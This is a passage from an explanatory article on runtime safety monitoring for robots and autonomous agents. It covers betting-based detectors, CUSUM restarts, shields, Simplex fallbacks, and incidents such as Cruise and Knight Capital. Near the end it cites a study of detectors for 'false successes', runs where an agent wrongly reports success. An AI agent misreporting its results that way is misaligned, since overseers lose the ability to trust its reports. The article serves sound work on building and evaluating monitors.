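This limit covers the entire run, however long it lasts. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as it has $20. Every bet is fair, so its average wealth never rises above the original $1. Let *p* be the chance that it has reached $20 by a given move. Its wealth is never negative, so the average at that move is at least 20*p*. Therefore 20*p* ≤ 1, and *p* is at most 0.05. This holds at every move, so extending the run can't push the chance above 5%. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality.

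The argument still holds if the success rate changes after every move, as long as it stays between 0.65 and 0.85. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for models of this kind and any monitor with the same false-alarm guarantee, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm at least as early on every run the model allows.

### How long an alarm takes

Because payoffs multiply, their logarithms add up. With the wind blowing, the average gain in the logarithm of the monitor's wealth is

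0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.0447 per move

The monitor needs a total gain of ln 20 ≈ 2.996, which takes about 2.996 / 0.0447 ≈ 67 moves. Individual runs can be faster or slower.

The best fixed bet multiplies the monitor's stake by the true probability of the outcome divided by the closest probability the model allows. This factor is 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.118 for a success and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.333 for a failure. The average logarithmic gain is 0.0507 per move, and an alarm takes about 59 moves. No fixed bet can raise the alarm much sooner, so even a monitor that knew the wind's strength in advance would need dozens of observations.

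A bet with a high average payoff can also be a poor choice. For example, a bet that pays 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 for a success and nothing for a failure has an average payoff of 1.12 in the wind. The monitor raises an alarm if the first 19 attempts all succeed, which has a probability of 38%. If any of them fails, the monitor loses all its money and can never raise an alarm.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the wind raised the success rate only to 0.88, the best fixed bet would need about 800 moves. The bet paying 1.1 or 0.4 would lose money, because it grows only when the success rate is above about 0.91. Making false alarms rarer adds comparatively little delay. Reducing α from 5% to 0.5% adds ln 10 / 0.0447, or about 51 moves.

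### How a brief change can end undetected

These calculations assume that the wind blows from the first move. Suppose instead that the agent first makes 50 moves in calm air, with a success rate of 0.75. The average change per move is then

0.75 ln 1.1 + 0.25 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.158

Over 50 moves, the logarithm of the monitor's wealth falls by about 7.88, leaving it with $0.0004. Once the wind starts, the monitor needs 7.88 / 0.0447 ≈ 176 moves to get back to $1 and another 67 to reach $20.

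If the wind stops after 100 moves, the monitor typically has about three cents and starts losing money again. The change has ended without an alarm. The bet that was best in the wind would not help, because it loses money faster in calm air. With that bet, the same 50 moves would add about 188 moves to the delay.

A monitor can avoid these losses by not betting while the model seems to fit. In practice, it places a bet that pays 1 for either outcome, which is fair and can't lose anything. One method that Kurečka and colleagues recommend for constructing bets produces this bet whenever the monitor's estimate of the success rate lies inside the model's range. But an estimate based on the whole history can be slow to leave that range. After 1,000 calm moves with 750 successes, the wind would have to blow for another 1,000 moves before the overall success rate passed 0.85.

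### Restarts and CUSUM

Another remedy is to give the monitor fresh money. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a classical method that does this. It goes back to work on continuous inspection that Page published in 1954, which *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) credits with formalising the problem of detecting a change soon after it happens. In the version described by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, the rule is

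new value = payoff × max(old value, 1)

If the value has fallen below $1, the monitor tops it up to $1 before the next bet, so old losses don't accumulate:

| Move | Result | Single account | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| 2 | Failure | $0.44 | $0.44 |
| 3 | Failure | $0.18 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Success | $0.19 | $1.10 |
| 5 | Success | $0.21 | $1.21 |
| 6 | Success | $0.23 | $1.33 |

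The related Shiryaev–Roberts method opens a new $1 account before every move and adds all the accounts together.

Both methods keep adding money, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm. Instead, if the monitor raises an alarm at a value of *A* dollars, the average time to the first false alarm is guaranteed to be at least *A* moves. With the old threshold of $20, that average could be as short as 20 moves. An operator who wants it to be at least 10,000 moves can use a threshold of $10,000, which an account opened when the wind starts reaches in ln 10,000 / 0.0447 ≈ 206 moves. Shin and colleagues note that this threshold can be much higher than CUSUM needs, but finding a valid lower one requires good knowledge of normal behaviour.

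The fresh money has to come out of the original dollar to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) reserve part of the dollar to open new accounts. In one of their schedules, the first account gets 61% of the dollar, the second 15%, the third 7% and so on, and the shares never add up to more than 100%. Suppose the windy-line monitor opens an account every 50 moves. If the wind starts after 50 calm moves, the second account has to turn 15 cents into $20, which takes about 109 moves.

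Accounts opened later are smaller and take longer to trigger an alarm. The table gives the approximate detection delay after a change for the bet paying 1.1 or 0.4. For the two methods with restarts, the figures are based only on the account opened when the wind starts.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Wind starts after 50 moves | After 5,000 | After 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | At most 5% chance ever | 243 moves | 17,700 | 1.8 million |
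| Restarts from a reserve | At most 5% chance ever | 109 | 284 | 490 |
| Restarts with new money | At least 10,000 moves on average | 206 | 206 | 206 |

In the second row, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, which Shin and colleagues say is typical under this guarantee. In the third row, the delay doesn't grow, but a monitor that kept running after each alarm could raise about 50 false alarms by move 500,000 and still meet its guarantee.

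### What the two guarantees allow

A monitor can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise false alarms early. For example, an alarm that sounds on the first move half the time, and otherwise at move 20,000, has an average time of about 10,000 moves. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) warns about this weakness and adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

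Some detectors with restarts satisfy such a limit automatically. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that their chance of a false alarm within the first *m* moves is at most *m*/*A*, where *A* is the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, that is at most 5% over the first 500 moves. A robot that starts afresh after every 500 moves would therefore get the same 5% limit per run from either kind of guarantee. For runs of known length, an engineer can also choose the CUSUM threshold to limit the chance of a false alarm per run, as *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) does.

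A less obvious drawback of the stricter guarantee is that the monitor may never detect a change. Saha and Ramdas study detectors that don't know in advance what normal behaviour is. If the new behaviour had been there from the start, there would be no change to detect, and a monitor with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm would have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. A finite number of observations from before the change usually can't reduce that chance to zero. The average delay is therefore infinite, so Saha and Ramdas give limits on the delay that hold with high probability.

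An operator who can easily reset a robot may prefer a guarantee on the average time between false alarms, since the detection delay stays short even late in a long run. If every alarm shuts down a whole warehouse, the 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm may be worth the longer delay.

### Mixtures of bets and useful features

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether there will be wind or how strong it will be. The monitor can divide its dollar among several bets and add up their winnings. The total is still fair, so the 5% guarantee still holds. If the monitor puts half its money on the best bet and loses the other half, the best bet has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 14 more moves. Kurečka and colleagues use 300 bets with randomly chosen settings. For an idealised version with infinitely many bets, they prove that the shortfall in log-wealth relative to the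 best single setting grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The choice of information behind the bets, which the researchers call *features*, can matter more than the number of bets. They compared several choices of features on a line of 13 cells where the agent tried to move left 90% of the time. Wind reduced the success rate of those moves to 55%.

| What the bets depend on | Average moves to an alarm |
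|---|---|
| True probabilities, as a reference | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after the move | 350 |
| How likely the model considered the outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for each cell and action | 2,100 |

The last monitor has to learn about the wind separately in each cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The monitor that uses positions can combine evidence from all the cells, so it quickly learns to bet on moves to the right.

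The monitor in the third row builds on *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), which scores each of a model's predictions against the outcome. Its own aim was to estimate how well the model predicts, using an interval that contains the true average score throughout the run with a chosen probability. Users can give more weight to particular events, such as the system leaving a set of states that, according to the model, it can never leave. However, the basic score is an average over the whole run, so 100 bad predictions after 9,900 good ones make up only 1% of it.

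Scores can also miss a large change completely. Suppose the agent chooses left and right equally often. In the wind, 5% of moves to the right fail and 45% of moves to the left fail. The overall failure rate is 25%, the same as in the model. A monitor that uses only how likely each outcome was can't detect the wind, no matter how much data it collects.

### Results from 925 test cases

Kurečka and colleagues tested these monitors on 925 cases built from 23 simulated environments, running each case 300 times for up to 10,000 steps. They altered the model's probabilities in nine ways, for example by swapping the most and least likely outcomes, or left out the wind in a grid world. When the environment fit the model, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit.

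The researchers measured missed changes in the 210,221 runs where a reference monitor, given the true probabilities, raised an alarm. The mixture of bets missed the change in 5.0% of these runs, the score-based monitor in 15.8%, and the monitor with separate estimates in 21.5%. These percentages exclude about 40,000 runs in which even the reference monitor raised no alarm, sometimes because the altered environment still fell within the model's range.

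Better features also improved mismatch detection. In the grid worlds, a mixture that used the agent's coordinates detected nearly twice as many mismatches as the standard mixture and 5.6 times as many as the monitor with separate estimates.

Computing time was not a serious obstacle. In the slowest environment, the average time per step on one processor core ranged from 0.02 milliseconds for the separate estimates to 6.5 milliseconds for the mixture. The time depends on the number of possible next states, not on the size of the whole model, which had more than 18 million states in the largest case. A robot that takes ten readings a second has 100 milliseconds to process each one, so collecting enough observations takes much longer than processing them.

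All these tests compared a fixed wrong model with a fixed environment, so the mismatch lasted from the first step to the last. This is the easiest situation for a monitor that accumulates evidence. The results don't show how many changes the monitors would miss if the wind rose and fell every hundred moves, but the calculation with 50 calm moves suggests that a monitor without restarts could miss many of these changes.

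### Monitoring a barrier certificate

A monitor can also test the safety argument itself. A *barrier certificate* is a function that assigns a nonnegative number to every state of a system. The number is at least 1 in every unsafe state and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system whose number starts at 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe, by the same reasoning as for false alarms.

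Engineers increasingly train neural networks to supply the function. The third condition may then be false in states that the training data did not cover, or become false when the surroundings change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests this condition by betting that the number will rise. If the monitor's stake is 2 and the number rises from 0.20 to 0.23, its wealth is multiplied by 1 + 2 × 0.03 = 1.06.

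The monitor sets its stake based on recent changes in the number. Each change loses 8% of its weight per step, so after 20 steps it has 19% of its original weight. Without this, an earlier fall could hide a recent rise. The monitor bets nothing while the weighted changes add up to less than zero, which limits its losses during calm periods.

Cao and colleagues also let the alarm threshold vary during a run. They tested this on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, and introduced faults in 180 runs, for example by reversing the direction of the arm's movements or pushing its hand with a constant force. After an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left its workspace.

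| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| Starts at about 546 and falls to 10 | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 22.2% |
| Starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10 | 27% | 10.6% |

Starting with a low threshold prevented the largest number of unsafe runs but gave the weakest guarantee. The paper proves that this can't be avoided in general, because a threshold that is ever below 1/α can't keep the limit at α for every possible stream of evidence. In practice, no run without a fault raised an alarm. Evaluating the function and updating the monitor took about 0.43 milliseconds per step.

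The limit applies to each run separately because the monitor restarts with $1 each time. At 5% per run, an operator could get five false alarms in 100 runs on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in those 100 runs below 5%, the operator would have to use α = 0.0005 for each run. In the windy-line example, that would raise the delay from 67 moves to about 170.

Giacobbe and colleagues work with *supermartingale certificates*, a larger family that includes barrier certificates and functions that prove other properties, such as that a robot will eventually reach its target. In their example, the function is the robot's distance from the target, which must fall by a certain amount per step on average. It falls by enough on level ground but not on a slope halfway along the route. An average over the whole route can hide this failure, so one version of their monitor gives more weight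 to observations from nearby positions, and another to recent observations.

In a simulated building whose heating loss had changed by 12%, the version based on nearby states detected the problem in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 732 observations. The version based on recent observations and the one that weighted all observations equally detected it in none. When the problem was temporary, the nearby-state and equal-weight versions each missed it in more than half the runs. The version based on recent observations detected it in more than half the runs at only one of the five memory lengths tested, with a median delay of 766 observations. An engineer therefore needs some idea of how long a change will last or where it will happen, or has to divide the monitor's money among several versions.

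Weak effects are hard to detect even when they are permanent. When Giacobbe and colleagues made a controller 5% weaker, the certificate was wrong at every step, but none of the three versions detected this in more than 19 of 50 runs. When the controller was 20% weaker, all three detected the problem in every run, with median delays between 1,349 and 2,264 observations. According to their formula for how long a problem must last to make detection likely, an effect half as strong needs roughly four times as many observations.

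### Mismatch without danger, and danger without mismatch

An alarm about the model doesn't mean that an accident is likely. In one of the simulated systems that Cao and colleagues tested, a new disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs. None of those runs became unsafe. On the windy line, the wind could help the agent if its goal is on the right, or endanger it if there is a drop there. The betting monitor would raise the same alarm in both cases, because it tests only whether the probabilities are right.

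Danger can also arise without an alarm. With some of the faults, the robot arm left its workspace after only 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. In other cases the environment still fits the model. If a model correctly gives a 1% chance of a collision, a collision doesn't contradict it. The risk can also rise within the range that a model allows. The windy-line model allows success rates of both 0.85 and 0.65, but if each failed move causes harm, a fall from the higher rate to the lower one increases the chance of harm per move from 15% to 35%.

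The warehouse robot therefore still needs a monitor that checks its distance from people and can stop it after one reading. An alarm from the model monitor calls for a different response, since the robot may be in no immediate danger. The alarm means that the robot's risk estimates may no longer be valid, and neither may any margins calculated from earlier runs using conformal prediction. It therefore makes sense for the robot to slow down or keep a greater distance until someone has checked the model or trained a new one.

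## Responding to an alarm and updating the monitor

A designer has to choose in advance a response to each kind of alarm and allow for the harm the response itself can do.

| Response | Time it needs | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent or an operator | Until the recipient reads the warning and acts | The recipient ignores it or acts too late |
| Ask a person to decide | Seconds to minutes | The agent keeps moving while it waits |
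| Block one action | The monitor's own checking time | The action was protective, or the task is half finished |
| Replace the action | Checking time plus the time to find a substitute | The substitute avoids one danger and creates another |
| Switch to a fallback | Switching time plus the journey to safety | The fallback suits a different situation |
| Stop | Braking time | A load spills, or the agent stops in a dangerous place |

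People respond too slowly to prevent most collisions. The operator in Tempe once needed three seconds to take control. A robot moving at 3 m/s covers 9 m in that time, so it has to slow down or stop before requesting help.

In *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, Bohne and Kisliuk match the response to the severity of the problem. If their farm robot's battery is too low to finish the plan but high enough to reach the base, the robot returns there, recharges and resumes. If it can't reach the base, it notifies an operator and shuts down. In ten simulated runs of five hours each, the robot responded as expected to 96% of the faults the researchers introduced. Two runs ended early because the robot could not dock with its charger. Simple remedies such as waiting briefly or restarting a component often worked.

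Refusing or stopping can do harm when the robot is in the middle of a task. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, cite an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. An emergency stop that ignored the liquid took 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. A stop that allowed for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5 degrees. If someone is approaching at 2 m/s, the arm has to begin the slower stop when the person is 28 cm further away.

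A humanoid robot that freezes halfway through a kick could fall over, so it sometimes needs a new way to finish a movement. In a test described in *CSF* (2026), a humanoid robot began a punch or kick aimed at an object, and then a person came into view. The program replaced the rest of the movement with a safe continuation that avoided completing the strike.

### A fallback for the wrong kind of collision

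On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.

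According to Cruise's recall report to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the software had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, so it made the car pull over out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

Stopping was the right first response. The car then caused further harm by pulling away, a response suited to a different kind of collision. When a diagnosis is uncertain, a designer can compare the harm each response would do if the diagnosis were wrong. Staying put after a side impact blocks a lane and risks a second crash, but pulling away with someone under the car can kill them.

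### Shields

A *shield* is a program that permits only the actions it classifies as safe. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys such programs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and overwrites any unsafe choice.

A tool builds a shield by treating the specification and a model of the environment as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. The shield permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation, whatever the environment does next.

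The robot in the earlier braking example needs 1.5 m to stop from 3 m/s. At 1.6 m from a person, it can still stop in time. After another tenth of a second at full speed, it would be 1.3 m away and no action could prevent a collision, so the shield has to trigger braking at 1.6 m.

If a new floor coating reduces the robot's braking deceleration to 2 m/s², the robot needs 2.25 m to stop, but the shield still doesn't require braking until the robot is 1.6 m from the person. The robot then reaches the person at √(3² − 2 × 2 × 1.6), or about 1.6 m/s, even though the shield approved every command.

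The enforcers in the survey give different guarantees, and a stale model can undermine each of them:

| Enforcer | What it does while its model is right | What a stale model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shield computed in advance | Permits no action that could lead to a violation | It permits actions that are no longer safe |
| Probabilistic shield | Blocks actions whose calculated risk exceeds a limit | The calculated risk is too low |
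| Online shield | Calculates the risk of the next few steps during operation | The risk is too low, and the calculation has no guaranteed time limit anyway |
| Control barrier function | Limits commands so that the system stays inside a safe region | Permitted commands take the system out of the region |
| Verified strategy with a check on its model | Keeps the agent safe while the surroundings fit the model | The guarantee ends, and the agent may choose unsafe actions |

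Some enforcers measure disturbances during operation and adjust their limits. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a sudden increase in disturbance still leads to temporarily unsafe behaviour, because the enforcer has to observe the increase before adjusting. If the environment is completely unknown, no enforcer can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

### The Simplex architecture

Shields grew out of an older design called the *Simplex architecture* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*). This design combines a capable but unverified controller, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. In the warehouse robot, a neural network might drive, while the trusted controller can only brake and move slowly to the side of the aisle.

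A shield corrects one action and lets the agent carry on, whereas Simplex hands control to a trusted controller. The switch has to happen while the trusted controller can still recover, so it requires a model of what that controller can do. On the new floor coating, the trusted controller also needs 2.25 m to stop, so a switch set for 1.5 m hands over too late. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes *model predictive shielding*, which checks each action and switches to a backup whenever it can't certify that the robot could recover afterwards.

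The enforcer also has to check often enough. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) compares a filter that checks the current state 200 times a second with a planner that checks a predicted state 20 times a second. At 3 m/s, a robot moves 1.5 cm between the filter's checks and 15 cm between the planner's. But the filter was designed for static surroundings, so its faster checks don't solve the problem of moving people.

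### Stopping a robot action that is already running

Blocking an action is harder when it lasts for minutes. In ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, long operations such as driving to a shelf are called actions. One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. Each action uses five message channels, and earlier versions of the ROSMonitoring tool treated these channels as unrelated.

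Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended the tool to connect all messages about the same goal. The right response to a violation then depends on how far the action has got:

| Where the violation appears | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Goal request | Rejects the goal before it reaches the program that would carry it out |
| Acceptance of the goal | Asks that program to cancel and tells the sender that the goal was rejected |
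| Progress report | Asks for cancellation and withholds the report |
| Final result | Reports the action as aborted |

Withholding a progress report without cancelling the goal would hide the problem from the sender while the robot continued. Cancelling the goal only sends a request to another program, so the robot may need more time to stop.

The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated mobile robot whose driving and arm software did not share information about their states. The monitor allowed driving to start only with the arm in one of two compact positions. While the robot was driving, it rejected new requests to move the arm or open the gripper. In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box when a program sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box without the monitor, but kept hold of it and continued driving when the monitor was running.

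These rules leave a gap. If the arm starts to move just before a driving request, it may still be close enough to its compact position to pass the check, and no rule stops either action afterwards. Another rule that rejects driving requests while the arm is moving would close the gap.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the monitor's delay with a trivial action that calculates number sequences. In the largest test, 400 goals took 0.88 seconds without the monitor and 8.77 seconds with it, an extra delay of about 20 milliseconds per goal. That delay is negligible for a five-metre drive, but it would matter for a robot that sends many short commands. The rule-checking program in this test approved everything automatically, and only one goal ran at a time, so real rules and simultaneous goals could add to the delay.

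### Shields that learn during operation

An adaptive shield updates its model while the agent works, without an engineer. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that infers changes in quantities such as friction and mass from the robot's recent movements. When an obstacle is close, the shield samples several possible actions, predicts where each leads and subtracts a margin for prediction error. It then picks from the safest actions that pass. If none passes, it picks the one with the best score, so the robot can carry out an action that failed the check.

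The shield reduced safety violations in simulated conditions outside its training range and increased computing time by 5% to 45%. The researchers have not tested it on a physical robot. They warn that users could become falsely confident if they trust its probabilities in conditions that the training data barely covered.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust a filter's caution instead of its learned model. At each step, the model predicts a compact description of the next camera image, and the filter compares this prediction with the description of the actual image. From recent errors it calculates a radius around the next prediction, and it evaluates the proposed action by the most dangerous situation within that radius. Larger errors widen the radius, so the filter intervenes earlier. The filter can learn from these errors before anything dangerous happens, unlike the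 adaptive methods that update only after a safety prediction has proved right or wrong.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Two earlier adaptive filters let it hit an obstacle. One relied on disagreement among several learned predictions, which stayed low because all of them were wrong in the same way. The new filter steered the car away in time. Its formal guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often the car crashes. The guarantee also requires each new run to resemble the calibration runs, which a sudden change can prevent.

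*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that learns transition probabilities. The shield starts with the possible transitions between states but not their probabilities. As the agent gathers experience, the shield narrows an interval around each probability. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it.

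The cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions, so it can fail to learn that some are safe. To avoid this, the agent ignores the shield 5% of the time and chooses a random action. This is acceptable in a simulation but hard to justify near people.

The researchers ran each version of the method 100 times in five simulated environments. More frequent updates did not always make the agent safer. These are the shares of unsafe episodes under the final policies in three of the environments:

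| Episodes between updates | Avoiding another aircraft | Avoiding a predator | Flying near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

One possible reason is that an early update, based on little data, can keep the agent on the first tolerable route it finds. The zero in the last column came with a very low task score. How far the shield looked ahead also affected safety. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, 40% of episodes were unsafe, but with a lookahead of 100 steps, none were.

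Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, so these results show learning about an unknown environment rather than a changing one. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield in simulated driving under changing conditions. The shield adjusts its margins to traffic density and to how much of a fixed safety budget remains. It cut the average collision rate to 0.7%, from 8.2% for an agent with no shield, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states that a shield with a learned model can give provable safety only if there are formal guarantees on the model's accuracy.

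### Knight Capital's unread warnings

In the days before 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. When the market opened, that server ran an old, defective function that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

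Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. In trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which caused those servers to malfunction in the same way. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident.

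The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their trading in real time and to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Firms must also have a process for acting on alerts as soon as possible and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds and, if its losses had built up evenly, lost about $850,000.

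However, the five-second limit covers only the alert. Knight's emails began about an hour and a half before the market opened, which was early enough. The EU's requirement for a process to act on alerts addresses Knight's failure more directly. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the trading without anyone reading an email.

### Updating the monitor

Knight's attempted repair also shows the danger of changing software before finding the cause of an alarm. For the warehouse robot on its new floor coating, a safer order would be:

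1. Contain the agent. The robot slows to 1 m/s and avoids busy aisles, so that an error in its stopping distance does less harm.
2. Diagnose the change. Brake tests on the old and new floors can show whether the coating or worn brakes are to blame. New training data would not repair a brake.
3. Collect new data. A robot limited to 1 m/s provides no evidence about braking from 3 m/s, so engineers also need faster test runs in an empty area.
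4. Recalibrate or relearn. If the predictions are still useful but less accurate, a new conformal margin may be enough. With a 10% error rate, that takes at least nine complete runs from the new conditions. If the floor is slippery only when wet, the model needs to include moisture.
5. Test the new monitor on runs that played no part in building it, including recorded violations that the old monitor caught. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such a step into its training loop, which keeps retraining a safety filter until it passes an evaluation and only then trains the agent with it.
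6. Replace the old monitor and transfer the history that the rules need.

It is easy to make a mistake when switching to the updated monitor. Suppose an engineer restarts the ROS 2 monitor while the robot is carrying a box down an aisle. The new monitor has no record that the robot is driving, so it would let the gripper open. To prevent this, the engineer can copy the old monitor's state into the new one, replay the log, or wait until the robot is idle before restarting. The engineer can also run both monitors, allowing only what both permit, until every action that began under the old one has finished.

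The history also has to be accurate. Tsai and colleagues describe a household robot that wipes up paint and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. A task record marked "cleaned" would let the robot wipe a chair with a dirty cloth. They propose keeping each restriction until the robot has evidence that it no longer applies, even if the task changes. Bohne and Kisliuk note that the remaining steps of a plan may no longer be possible after an interruption, so the agent's plan needs checking too.

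### Learning unsafe behaviour as normal

Recalibrating a monitor on recent behaviour can stop it from flagging behaviour that is still dangerous. Suppose a monitor flags the closest 5% of a robot's passes by people, and engineers recalibrate it every month using the previous month's runs. In January, the robot usually passes people at 2 m and the threshold is 1.4 m. By June, it usually passes them at 1.2 m and the threshold has fallen to 0.7 m. The monitor still flags about 5% of passes, so the alarm rate looks normal, but a pass at 0.8 m no longer raises an alarm.

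Automatic changes to the rules carry the same risk. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the rules conflict. The system pauses the agent and relaxes the assumption to fit what happened. If the rules are then impossible to satisfy, the system weakens them as well, in this case by requiring pumping only when there is no methane.

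In the tests, the repaired shield satisfied the new rules in every evaluation run, while a fixed shield that enforced both original rules failed every time. But the repaired shield was judged against the repaired rules, which allow the water to stay high while methane is present. That is a reasonable choice if an explosion is worse than a flood, and a person should confirm it. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that replacing every assumption and requirement with "true" trivially solves the adaptation problem, but the resulting specification permits all behaviour.

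*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that avoids this by keeping the safety condition fixed while it improves its estimates of unknown quantities during operation. In the warehouse, the monitor could automatically update the stopping distance *s* in the rule *d* ≥ *s* + 0.5, but a person would have to approve any change to the rule itself. Engineers should also label the runs that raised alarms before adding them to the training data, because a run may have ended without an accident only by luck.

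## Measuring whether a monitor works when conditions change

Engineers who label the runs that raised alarms can use the same labels to judge the monitor. Four measures cover most of what an operator needs to know:

- *Missed violations* are real violations for which the monitor raises no alarm, or raises one too late for the response to help.
- *False alarms per hour* are the alarms that the monitor raises in an hour of operation although the condition it tests for is absent.
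- *Warning time* runs from the alarm to the moment when the violation happens, or would have happened without a response.
- *Lost availability* is the share of working time that the agent spends stopped, slowed or waiting because of the monitor.

A lower alarm threshold usually gives fewer misses and longer warnings but more false alarms and lost time, so these measures belong together. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports such a set of measures for monitors that predict whether neural network training will fail. One of the best monitors caught 41 of 100 failures and raised false alarms on about 20% of 200 healthy runs. By the paper's figures, stopping every run that triggered an alarm would have saved as much computing as 20 full runs use, but wasted as much as 34 use.

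### Why accuracy per observation misleads

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor makes ten checks a second, and each check of a safe situation has a 0.0001 chance of a false alarm. The monitor then makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises an average of 3.6 false alarms. If a real violation occurs once in 100 hours, there are 360 false alarms for every real violation.

The monitor's accuracy is still about 99.99%, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would score even higher. If the violation lasts two seconds, the silent monitor is wrong in only 20 of 3.6 million checks, which makes it 99.9994% accurate.

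The harm from false alarms depends on the response to them. If the robot stops for 30 seconds after each one, it loses 3% of its working time. If a person has to restart it, which takes five minutes, it loses 30%.

A designer could require three positive checks in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. This would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent, but glare that causes one false positive will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. The rule also delays every true alarm by 0.2 seconds, and the robot in the earlier braking example had only 0.18 seconds to spare.

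Ferreira and colleagues also warn that accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so it can't show how many alarms will be false.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results for a detector of false successes, which are runs where an agent wrongly reports success. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes. If false successes were ten times rarer and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 91% of its flags would be wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*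 (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) concludes that a monitor with this weakness should rank runs for human review, not replace the review.

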